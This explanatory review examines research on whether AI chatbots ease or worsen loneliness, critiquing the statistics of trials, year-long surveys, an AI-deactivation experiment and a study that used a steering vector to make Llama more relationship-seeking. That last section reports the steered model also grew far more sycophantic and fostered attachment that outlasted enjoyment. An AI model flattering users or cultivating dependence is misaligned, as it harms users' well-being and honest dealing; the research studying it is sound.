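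Some trials have had better results. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness chatbot ended with better emotional and general well-being than students without it. In a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano summarise, people who talked to a chatbot about their feelings for ten minutes a day came to enjoy spending time with others more. In both studies the comparison group had no new daily activity, so the benefit might come from the chatbot or from taking time each day to think about one's life, which people could also do by keeping a diary.

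### Four weeks with different versions of ChatGPT

The largest of these trials came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 981 people they had asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to talk about personal topics such as gratitude, impersonal topics such as the history of technology, or anything the person liked. This made nine groups, all of which used a chatbot.

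Over the month, loneliness in the whole sample fell slightly, by about 0.02 points a week on a four-point scale, and people also spent slightly less time with others. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. In the trial by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness also fell among people who only answered questions for a week, so we would expect a small decline even if ChatGPT had no effect.

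The trial can show whether one version of ChatGPT had different effects from another, but the paper has two abstracts that seem to disagree about this. One reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions. According to the other, in the version dated 25 March 2025, voice chatbots "initially appeared beneficial" for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank at high levels of use.

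The paper contains two statistical models, and each abstract fits one of them. The first model uses every weekly measurement and accounts for each person having provided five. In this model, the estimated effect of either voice on loneliness is −0.02 points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 0.02, so the effect could easily be zero. The assigned voice or topic had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes (loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use).

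In the second model, which compares people's final scores, both voices do better than text. The neutral voice lowers loneliness by 0.040 points and the engaging voice by 0.034, both statistically significant. But the table lists 981 people and 4,896 degrees of freedom, which would fit 4,905 observations, or exactly five per person. If the model did count everyone five times, its estimates would appear more than twice as precise as they were. Correcting for this would raise the standard error from 0.014 to about 0.03, and the effect on loneliness would no longer be distinguishable from zero. Another model in the paper's appendix, with a standard error of 0.03, shows no significant effect of voice on loneliness. The engaging voice is still associated with lower emotional dependence in that model, so that result is somewhat more reliable.

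Both models also adjust for how many minutes a day people spent chatting, which causes a subtler problem because voice itself affected how long they chatted. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day by text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Adjusting for time means comparing, for example, a text user and an engaging-voice user who both chat for five and a half minutes. That is more than average for text but slightly less than average for the engaging voice, so the text user is probably the keener of the two. If lonely people tend to be keen users, the text user is also likely to be lonelier, and voice will look better even if it had no effect on loneliness. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report on the same trial, also gives the voice result "when controlling for usage duration". Comparing the groups as assigned, without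 adjusting for minutes, would avoid the problem.

The word "initially" is misleading too, because the analysis compares light users with heavy users and doesn't show the benefit of voice wearing off over the weeks. For loneliness, even the evidence that heavier users benefited less is weak, because the advantage of voice did not shrink significantly with use. The neutral voice did lose its advantage on two other outcomes, as its heavy users socialised less and reported more problematic use than heavy users of text.

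The nine randomly assigned groups may also have become less alike during the month. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981. They removed anyone who skipped three days in a row, wrote too few messages or used the wrong version. A flat, professional voice, for example, may have driven away a different sort of person than text did.

### Findings that random assignment does not cover

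The result that drew most attention from the ChatGPT trial was that people who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. This held in both statistical models. The differences in loneliness were small, at about 0.03 points on the four-point scale (0.04 standard deviations) for each standard deviation of extra daily use. The same extra use went with 0.04 to 0.15 standard deviations more emotional dependence, depending on the statistical model.

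The study did not randomly assign how long people chatted. Participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to 28. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which addresses the possibility that heavy users were already lonelier, but not the effect of events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might chat more and feel lonelier because of the breakup, and the data would look the same as if chatting had made them lonelier.

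A trial could test whether longer use makes people lonelier by assigning some people five minutes a day and others thirty. In the existing data, being assigned a voice chatbot led people to chat up to 40% longer than the text group, and they were no lonelier at the end. This is only weak evidence that longer use doesn't increase loneliness, because the extra time was less than two minutes a day and voice may have effects of its own.

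Guingrich and Graziano's explanation of who feels the effects of a companion chatbot has a similar weakness. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the connection between two things runs through a third. People who started with a stronger desire to connect attributed more human qualities to Replika (coefficient 0.54), and those who attributed more human qualities to it reported that it had affected their relationships more (0.30). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect path of 0.16 (interval 0.03 to 0.33), a little over half of the whole connection between the desire to connect and the reported effect on relationships.

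The desire to connect, anthropomorphism and the reported effects were related in the way the theory predicts. The link between the desire to connect and anthropomorphism is reasonably firm, because the researchers measured the desire before anyone had used Replika. That link was absent among the game players. Loneliness did not predict anthropomorphism, and psychologically vulnerable participants did not report larger effects than others.

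The second link is much less firm because the researchers randomly assigned people to use Replika, but not to see it as human. People who found the chats helpful might have come to see Replika as more human as a result, or people enthusiastic about AI might have given high answers to both questions. The word game results support the latter explanation. People who attributed human qualities to the crossword also reported a bigger effect on their relationships, with a coefficient of 0.31, almost the same as for Replika, though seeing a crossword as human is unlikely to have caused that effect.

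The analysis also relied on participants' own ratings of how harmful or helpful the chats had been for their social interactions and relationships. For the mediation analysis, Guingrich and Graziano counted only the size of the rated effect, whether good or bad. Most of those who saw Replika as human thought that it had helped. Anthropomorphism made no detectable difference on the separate social health scale, which covered people's actual friendships and support. To find out whether anthropomorphism changes relationships, researchers would have to vary it, for example by giving some people a chatbot that talks like a person and others the same chatbot with a machine-like manner. Kirk and colleagues came close when they randomly varied how far a chatbot sought a bond with its user.

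### How relief can repeat without adding up

The trials differ in what they compared a chatbot with, and this accounts for much of the difference in their conclusions.

| Trial | People | Length | Compared with | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | 1,381 | 15 minutes | Unemotional assistant; restricted program | Companion reduced it most |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily sessions | 676 | 7 days | Rating one's loneliness once a day | Lower after chats, but the gap did not grow |
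| Li and colleagues | 296 | 2 weeks | Texting a peer; writing a daily sentence | Same as writing; peer did better |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | No clear difference between versions |

The rest of the difference comes from when researchers measured loneliness. Suppose a student's loneliness score is 40 every evening. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot lowers it to 34, but by the next evening it is back to 40. A researcher who measures before and after each chat will correctly record a six-point drop on all fourteen days, while one who gives the student a questionnaire on day 15 will correctly record no change. Li calls the chatbot a "digital painkiller", which relieves the symptom for a while without treating its cause.

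The two researchers would also be asking about different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked how people felt at that moment, which a pleasant conversation can change. The questions on the full UCLA scale are about more lasting things, such as whether anyone knows the person well. The answers depend mostly on the people in someone's life, who are the same after two weeks with Sam as before. A fellow student can become one of those people, or introduce the student to others. Hepburn, who interviewed Li, gives the example of a peer inviting the other along to a game night.

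Li's team used a GPT model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations and found that Sam showed more empathy than the human partners did, but that students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards a peer. This suggests another explanation to Li, who suspects that being able to care for someone is part of what makes people feel they matter. The trial can't separate this from the simpler explanation that a peer helps students start a social life, because students who texted a person got both someone to care for and a way to meet people.

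Participants did not seem to get hooked on the chatbots. Li's team left the chat rooms open for an extra week, and 33% of the human pairs kept using them, compared with 14% of the students paired with Sam and 3% of the diary writers. Four weeks after the Princeton trial ended, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had kept chatting at all, while 62% of the game players had kept playing.

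However, most of these people had not chosen a companion chatbot. In the ChatGPT trial, 71.5% had never used one, and the average participant chatted for little more than the required five minutes a day. Chatting may therefore have helped or harmed them less than it would people who seek out a companion because they are lonely. A trial that pays volunteers to chat for a few weeks is also weak evidence about people who have talked to the same chatbot every night for years.

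## What happens to regular users over a year, and when they stop

Researchers ask trial volunteers to use a chatbot, but people who have used one for years chose to, so it is hard to separate the chatbot's effects on them from whatever led them to use it. Some researchers have surveyed the same users repeatedly over about a year, hoping that the order of changes will reveal the cause. Zhao and colleagues instead paid regular ChatGPT users to stop for two weeks.

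### Testing which comes first

A cause has to come before its effect, so a second survey of the same people can help. Take people who are equally lonely today, and ask whether the heavier chatbot users among them are lonelier four months later. Then take people who use chatbots equally today, and ask whether the lonelier ones use them more four months later. A cross-lagged panel model tests both at once, with one equation for each:

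L₂ = a × L₁ + b × U₁ + error

U₂ = c × U₁ + d × L₁ + error

L is loneliness, U is how much someone uses chatbots for company, and the subscripts mark the first and second surveys. The error terms stand for everything else that affects the later scores. The coefficients a and c measure how much people's loneliness and chatbot use persist between surveys. The coefficient b is the extra loneliness that follows heavier use, and d is the extra use that follows greater loneliness. These two are the cross-lagged paths that give the model its name. People who fear that chatbots replace friends expect both to be positive. Supporters of chatbots expect b to be negative, and sceptics expect it to be close to zero.

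Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 0.1, c is 0.7 and d is 0.15, with every score in standard deviations from the average. Ann starts the year with average loneliness but uses a chatbot much more than most people. Ben is lonely and uses a chatbot an average amount. If we ignore the error terms and repeat the sums every four months, we get these scores:

| Month | Ann's loneliness | Ann's use | Ben's loneliness | Ben's use |
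|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Ann's loneliness at month 4, for example, is 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. Use makes Ann lonelier and loneliness makes Ben use the chatbot more, but the feedback between use and loneliness has very little effect at these values. If chatbots had no effect on loneliness, Ben would end the year at 0.22 instead of 0.24.

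Ben's quick recovery shows a weakness of the model. It assumes that everyone drifts back towards the average, but some people are shy or isolated for decades, so it can give a false result. Suppose chatbots have no effect on anyone, and half the variation in loneliness and half the variation in chatbot use come from the same lasting shyness, while the rest comes from passing circumstances. Loneliness now, use now and loneliness later would all correlate with one another at 0.5, and the model would estimate b as (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.33. One loneliness score is an imperfect guide to how shy someone is, so their chatbot use adds information about their shyness and helps predict their later loneliness without causing it.

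In 2015 the methodologist Ellen Hamaker and her colleagues proposed a version of the model that compares people with their own usual level. Researchers can use it to test whether someone who uses a chatbot more than usual is lonelier than usual at the next survey, so lasting differences between people are removed from the comparison. The model requires at least three surveys, because two are too few to separate a person's usual level from the ups and downs around it.

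### Twelve months in four countries

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. Both psychologists also took part in the trial of the chatbot Sam. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys, but only 979 answered all four. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as chatting for company.

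People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more at the next, and those who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later. This is the two-way pattern of Ann and Ben, but it depends on how the researchers measured loneliness. They measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but increased use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

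In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the split by describing social connection as part of a stable self-image, which a year of occasional chatting would hardly change, whereas a feeling of isolation can shift within months. This is plausible, but the split could also be due to chance. Even if chatbots had no effect on either measure, the probability that at least one of the two tests would come out significant is up to one in ten. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

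Life events might also explain the pattern, since a break-up could make someone lonelier and lead them to talk to a chatbot. Folk and Dunn asked about break-ups, house moves, new relationships and new children. Hedrih reports that people who had been through a break-up felt less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more, so break-ups are an unlikely explanation. Depression that develops gradually would be harder to rule out, because it has no specific date that a survey could ask about.

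*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared people's Reddit posts from before and after they started using a companion chatbot. It found mixed changes, including more language about loneliness. This fits the isolation result, but people may also start using a companion just as their lives are getting worse.

### A year on Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues studied people with a much stronger habit. They first surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users between September 2024 and September 2025, half of whom had already been on the platform for over a year. About twelve months after their first survey, 439 answered again, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots.

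Use tended to become more personal among the 331 who continued. The share who described their chatbots in words that suggested companionship rose from 52% at the first survey to 66% a year later. Those who had used them most intensively at the start were more likely to use them for company and confide in them a year later.

The researchers then tested whether use predicted well-being, which they measured with six questions on matters such as satisfaction with life, loneliness and belonging. Simplified, their equation for intensity of use came out as:

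W₂ = 0.75 × W₁ − 0.03 × U₁ − 0.08 × U₂ + other terms

Well-being and intensity of use are both measured in standard deviations. People's earlier well-being was by far the best predictor of their later well-being. The direct path from earlier use to later well-being was −0.03, but it could easily be zero, since its interval runs from −0.13 to 0.06. Earlier use also predicted later use, with a coefficient of 0.42. Multiplying this by −0.08, the coefficient from later use to later well-being, gives an indirect path of −0.03. The two paths add up to about −0.06, so someone who began the year one standard deviation above average in use would end it with slightly lower well-being.

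Only the indirect path is statistically significant, and it relies on the link between use and well-being at the second survey. People may chat more in a month when they feel miserable, which would produce the same link. With only two surveys, the researchers could not use Hamaker's method to separate people's usual levels from changes from those levels. They also did not estimate whether unhappy users went on to use chatbots more, which Folk and Dunn found on both of their measures.

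### Does less time with people explain it?

Zhang and colleagues argue that chatbots lower well-being by reducing time spent with others in person. The difference in well-being they attribute to this is tiny, at −0.02 standard deviations. It is the product of two associations, −0.17 between chatbot use and time with others and 0.14 between time with others and well-being.

The figures do not support the abstract's claim that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link. After the researchers accounted for in-person contact, a direct association of −0.06 remained between use and well-being, out of a total of about −0.08, so contact accounts for a little over a quarter of the link. The researchers stress that the direct association was no longer significant, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.01, but a non-significant estimate is not necessarily zero. Among the 331 people who still used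 chatbots, the direct association was −0.11 and significant, and contact accounted for only about a sixth of the total.

Even for the part of the association that runs through in-person contact, the direction of cause is unclear, because the same survey measured chatbot use, time in person and well-being. Chatbot use may have led someone to see friends less and feel worse. Or a close friend may have moved away, leaving the person sadder and with more evenings to fill with a chatbot. Or the person may have become depressed, stopped going out and turned to the chatbot for comfort. All three would produce the same correlations, so multiplying two of the coefficients cannot show which happened.

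Asking about time in person in the first survey too would have helped. The equation that predicts time in person also doesn't directly adjust for earlier well-being, so some of the −0.17 could come from people who were already unhappy and withdrawn. Even with an earlier measure of time in person, the researchers would have needed to compare any fall in contact with the general trend. Pfeifer and Mehl estimated from audio recordings that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

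To check whether timing mattered, Zhang and colleagues simulated chatbot use at points between the two surveys by blending people's first and second answers. More use was associated with lower well-being in every blend, which they take as reassurance. But the association weakened as the first survey counted for more. If past use lowered well-being, we might expect the opposite. The pattern fits at least as well with people chatting more when they feel bad.

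### The people who did not come back

Of the people who took the first survey, 63% did not take the second, mostly because the researchers could no longer contact them. About 60% of the original sample had left Prolific, the website the researchers used to recruit and pay participants. Of the roughly 480 people still on the site, more than 90% took the second survey.

People could have left the survey website for reasons unrelated to chatbots, but those who returned were not typical. Each standard deviation of more intense use at the start was associated with about 37% lower odds of returning, and each standard deviation of higher well-being with about 27% lower odds. The heaviest users, who worry researchers most, were therefore the most likely to be missing. These differences also make simple before-and-after averages misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 at the first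 survey and 4.41 at the second, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned, who were unhappier to begin with.

The researchers used a Heckman correction to adjust for this, estimating each person's chance of returning and adding a term based on that chance to their equations for well-being. To separate the effect of dropping out from other effects, it helps to include a variable that affects whether people return but not how they feel. They used the number of tasks each person had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who came back. But someone who spends many hours on paid surveys at home may also see fewer people, so the number of tasks may be related to well-being. The researchers acknowledge that the correction can't remove all the bias.

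### Confiding in a chatbot

*The Rise of AI Companions*, the same group's earlier study of Character.AI users, is now published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Among people who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, it linked sharing more personal thoughts and feelings with a chatbot (self-disclosure) to lower well-being. Confiding in a friend is usually linked to better well-being.

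The researchers compared these people with other Character.AI users on a seven-point well-being scale. Among users who confided an average amount, companionship users scored 0.28 points lower than the others. They scored about 0.66 points lower among users who confided one standard deviation more than average, and about 0.10 points higher among those who confided one standard deviation less.

This result is fragile. Only about 133 people named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. When the researchers instead identified companionship users from the words people chose to describe their chatbots, the extra gap shrank to 0.11 and was no longer significant. The donated chats also suggest another explanation. Of the chats with high self-disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in a crisis have more to confide, and their well-being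 would be low even if confiding did them no harm.

In the paper's own model, more intensive use in general went with higher well-being, and the association was stronger among people with few close ties (about 0.36 points for each standard deviation of use) than among people with many (0.14). Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reported a link between intensive use and poor well-being among people with few confidants, which the model does not support. The researchers did find lower well-being among a narrower group, intensive users who had come mainly for companionship.

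The scale may explain some of the positive association, since it counts people as more intensive users if they say they are proud of using chatbots, which unhappy people may be less likely to say. The later study by Zhang and colleagues also differed by adjusting for earlier well-being, so it measured whether users had become happier or unhappier rather than which users were happier to begin with.

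The two studies almost certainly share most of their participants, although the researchers do not mention this in either paper. Both recruited American native English speakers through Prolific who had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three chatbots, and both paid them $4. The earlier study has 1,131 people and the later one 1,182. In the first, 48.5% were men and 40.3% were single, compared with 48.1% and 40.6% in the second. Average answers to the questions about use differ by at most 0.07 points. We would expect gaps this small if the researchers had kept the original 1,131 people and added 51 lighter users. If so, the one-year study follows up the earlier sample, and matching results at the first survey do not independently confirm each other.

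### Two weeks without AI

The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues has a great advantage over these surveys because the researchers chose at random who stopped using AI. Between May and July 2026, they installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI websites for either fourteen days or one. Participants answered five surveys and eleven short daily questionnaires during the trial, then a follow-up survey two weeks after it ended. Most of them used AI for work and practical tasks, and 84% named productivity as their most frequent use.

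Besides the drop in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations, the fourteen-day group reported seeing people in person more often (0.18) and feeling better supported (0.10). In the daily questionnaires, the gap between the groups in the number of people they dealt with grew over the fortnight, so the change was probably not just due to the novelty of the first few days. The amount they worked, their mood and their general well-being did not change significantly, so the benefit seems to have been limited to their social lives.

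When the fourteen-day group described how their social lives had changed, only 7.7% of answers mentioned asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. More people described seeking out conversation in general (18.8%), and some mentioned having more free time (9.2%) or being more present with others (8.5%). About 42% noticed little or no change.

A mediation analysis supports the idea that more and better time with people reduced loneliness. People who socialised more, or enjoyed it more, a week into the trial were less lonely at the end. This evidence is stronger than the one-year study's, because the researchers chose at random who gave up AI and measured social life before the outcome. But they did not randomise how much people socialised, so people who were already becoming less lonely may have gone out more as a result.

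The benefit was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT. We would see this if the effects of AI build up slowly as people reorganise their lives around it. But account age could not be randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

### How far to trust the result

Participants knew whether they had lost access to AI, and many would have guessed that the researchers hoped going without it would do them good. The one-day control group was meant to reduce this problem, but giving up AI for a day feels very different from giving it up for two weeks. It is some reassurance that mood did not change, since someone who wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported a better mood as well. But a person who has heard that AI isolates people might expect to feel less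 lonely without it, but not happier.

After two weeks, 86% of the people who gave up AI were still answering, compared with 74% of the control group. If the 82 people who left the control group had become much less lonely than those who stayed, their absence would exaggerate the benefit of the break. By a rough calculation, they would have to have improved by about 0.4 standard deviations more than those who stayed to account for the whole effect. That is four times the size of the effect, so dropout alone probably does not explain it. Zhao and colleagues also got similar results when they gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to leave.

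The payments also differed, with people able to earn $80 for staying off AI for fourteen days or $5.71 for one day, on top of $22.25 for the surveys. The extra money probably kept people in the trial. It might also have paid for a few evenings out, but then we would expect their mood to improve too. It also gave people a reason to hide any lapses. The researchers could detect ChatGPT messages on any device, but they relied on people's honesty about other chatbots on their phones. Among people in the fourteen-day group who finished, 81% kept to the rules. Lapses would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the effect of a complete break.

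The trial excluded anyone who would have wanted more than $40 a week to give up AI, so it cannot show how a break would affect the people most attached to AI.

Participants reported their own loneliness and how many people they saw, and one comparison suggests that such reports can mislead. Two weeks after the trial, the fourteen-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group (0.43 standard deviations). But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the recorded difference in time spent was small and not statistically significant. The records leave out other AI programs, and people who share them may differ from the other participants. Still, people who have just finished a break may exaggerate how much their habits have changed, and they could exaggerate their social lives in the same way.

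The gap in loneliness was larger in the follow-up survey, at 0.16 standard deviations, but this is weak evidence that the benefit grew. Only 442 of the 625 people answered, the analysis used a different statistical model, and the interval implied by the reported figures runs from about 0.03 to 0.30, which includes the earlier 0.10. If the fourteen-day group was still using AI less, the gap may also reflect their lighter use rather than a lasting effect of the break.

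The researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 or more. When a trial is too small to detect weak effects reliably, those that reach significance tend to be overestimates, so the true effect may be below 0.10. The registered plan was to compare people's answers at the start and the end, but the researchers also used all the surveys in between. They report that the planned kind of analysis gave similar estimates. OpenAI funded the participants' compensation but had no role in the design or analysis, and the result is unfavorable to its product.

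### Why stopping and starting can give different answers

Two weeks without AI made people slightly less lonely, but the trials that gave people a chatbot for a few weeks did not make them clearly lonelier. These results are compatible, partly because the treatments were so different. Most participants in the chatbot trials added a few minutes of conversation to their day, whereas Zhao and colleagues took away a tool that people used for recipes, shopping and work, along with every similar tool they could block.

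The people differed too. A newcomer who chats for ten minutes a day still has the same friends and still asks them for help. A regular user may have stopped asking colleagues questions a year ago, and would have to recover that habit when the chatbot is gone.

Time with friends may also recover more slowly than it fell, or not recover fully. Suppose a woman used to spend ten hours a week with friends. After a month of using a chatbot she spends 9.8 hours, and after two years she spends eight. If she then stops for two weeks, she may get back only to 8.5, because some of her friends have made other plans. A one-month trial would correctly measure a loss of 0.2 hours and a two-week break a gain of 0.5, but neither would measure the two hours she lost over two years.

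A short break could also exaggerate the effect. People who know they will get ChatGPT back in two weeks can postpone the dull work it does for them and enjoy the change. If they gave it up for good, they would have to do that work themselves and might have less time for friends.

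## Attachment to chatbots, and whether it outlasts enjoyment

People sometimes keep wanting a thing after it has stopped giving them much pleasure. Addiction researchers call the pleasure "liking" and the pull towards more of it "wanting", and the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge based a theory of drug addiction on this difference. In Berridge's experiments, rats that had lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, still made the faces rats make when they taste sugar but no longer went to get food. Long-term drug users can show the opposite pattern, craving a drug they enjoy less than they once did. Liking and wanting usually rise and fall together, so a gap between them may be an early sign of trouble.

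Kirk and colleagues suspected that the way companies train chatbots could create this gap between attachment and enjoyment. Developers typically adjust their models to suit people's ratings of single, short interactions, which favour whatever pleases at first. If people enjoy a chatbot's friendliness on the first day, are bored with it by the twentieth and are still reluctant to stop, those ratings would reflect only their early enjoyment.

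### Turning a chatbot's friendliness up and down

To test this, the researchers needed chatbots that differed in how strongly they sought a bond with the user. Written instructions don't reliably create this difference, because a user can undo them by saying "talk to me like we're close friends". In simulated conversations, such requests shifted chatbots that relied on written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking.

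Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal processing instead, using a steering vector. As a language model reads text, each of its layers turns every word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer:

new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The researchers trained v on pairs of replies to the same message, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. Over thousands of examples, they adjusted v so that adding it did more to raise the probability of the first reply and lower that of the second. They also trained it in reverse, so that subtracting v made the model colder.

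The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta lets anyone download and modify, at five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual. If a user mentions a bad day at work, a model at +1 might claim to have had days like that itself, while a model at −1 might simply list ways to deal with a difficult manager. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated how relationship-seeking the model was in conversations, and their ratings rose steadily with the dose. Under the same simulated requests to change manner, the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

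The vector changed sycophancy as well as friendliness. The model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than in the main trial. The trial therefore cannot separate the effects of a chatbot that seeks a bond from the effects of one that agrees too readily.

Of the 2,028 British adults who enrolled, 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned half to talk about emotional and personal matters and half to debate government policy. They gave half of the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session and answered another survey about a month later.

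### Four weeks of liking and wanting

After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 (boring) to 100 (engaging). The relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) led the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) by 11 points in the first session and by 4 points in the twentieth. About half of that change came from falling ratings of the relationship-seeking versions, which dropped by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month. The rest came from ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions, which rose by 0.19 points a session. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the relationship-avoiding ones.

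People liked the moderately friendly version, at a dose of 0.5, better than the most effusive one, and attachment also peaked at 0.5. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. The study tested only five doses, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

The location of the peak matters because commercial chatbots may be approaching it. The researchers used an AI model to grade relationship-seeking in replies from 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025. Scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28.

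The trial measured separation distress by asking participants every Friday how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". People with relationship-seeking chatbots scored 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than people with relationship-avoiding ones. Sadness also rose in every group, by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with friendlier chatbots.

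Most of that rise came in the final week, when the conversations were about to end for good, so the statement meant something different from what it had meant on earlier Fridays. Responses may even have reflected regret at the end of a paid study that participants overwhelmingly said they had enjoyed. This weakens the evidence that attachment grew steadily, but it affects the 6-point difference less because every group faced the same ending.

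Fading novelty is not worrying in itself, since couples and friends also lose their early excitement, but they usually come to understand each other better. In this study, people felt less understood by the chatbot over the weeks, and the decline was steeper for friendlier versions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that how much people wanted the chatbot no longer matched how much they liked it. However, people with friendly versions still felt much better understood over the month as a whole, by 10 points.

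What people talked about also affected attachment. Those who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Reliance covered acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to consult it between sessions. The friendly versions raised it by only 2.7 points. Memory made little difference to attachment, although people noticed it. People whose chatbot remembered nothing were more inclined to think it did if it was friendly.

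All these ratings are self-reported, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and leaving at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and they had reported more separation distress than those who left at once (66 points against 36).

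Some of those goodbyes were probably just good manners. The single-session study gives some idea of how many, because its participants had hardly had time to become attached. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session. Since 44% of people said goodbye after a month, this implies that about 28% did after one session. The share was therefore roughly 1.6 times as high after a month, although the paper describes it as twice as high. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, and people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may already be fonder of chatbots.

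The goodbyes also did not rise steadily with friendliness. They were most common at the moderate dose, but the coldest version drew many too, and the friendly and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other doses.

People who had used a friendly chatbot for a month also rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship. A single session had no such effect a month later. The month-long trial ended with the goodbye, so it cannot show whether participants acted on this intention or how long their sadness lasted. In the trials with Replika and the chatbot Sam, few participants kept chatting once they were free to stop.

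### One extra case for every 23 people

Averages can hide opposite changes in different people, so the researchers also estimated trends for each person. They measured liking with the daily ratings and wanting with the weekly answers about sadness, then grouped people by whether each trend rose or fell.

| Liking | Wanting | Researchers' description | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Aligned engagement | 45.2% |
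| Down | Down | Aligned disengagement | 18.1% |
| Up | Down | Healthy satiation | 13.8% |
| Down | Up | Signs of dependency | 23.0% |

They then asked how much a friendly chatbot raised the chance of the last pattern, using a figure from medicine called the number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected in the exposed group − share affected in the comparison group)

For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed signs of dependency, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. The paper also gives an odds ratio of 1.28. The two figures are consistent if about 21% of people with a relationship-avoiding chatbot showed signs of dependency, compared with about 25% of people with a relationship-seeking one. Most of the people who showed these signs with a relationship-seeking chatbot would therefore probably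 have shown them with a relationship-avoiding one too.

"Harm" is a strong word for this pattern. Someone counts as a case if their enjoyment fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly, and sadness rose for most people in the last week. The definition doesn't require lost sleep, neglected work or failed attempts to stop. The estimate is also imprecise. The reported one-sided p-value of 0.025 implies a 95% confidence interval from almost no extra cases to about 9 per 100 people.

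The result is firmer for the combination closest to a real companion chatbot. The number needed to harm fell to 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly chatbot to people who debated policy with a cold one. By the same calculation, about 27% of the first group and 18% of the second showed the pattern.

### No gain in emotional or social health

The relationship-seeking versions made no difference to emotional health and no clear difference to social health, which combined loneliness with ties to friends and family. The estimate for social health was 0.04 standard deviations in their favour, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. They improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

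People who talked about their feelings for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.11). Topics were assigned at random, so the topic probably caused the difference. But this comparison can't show whether the emotional conversations harmed people or the political ones helped them.

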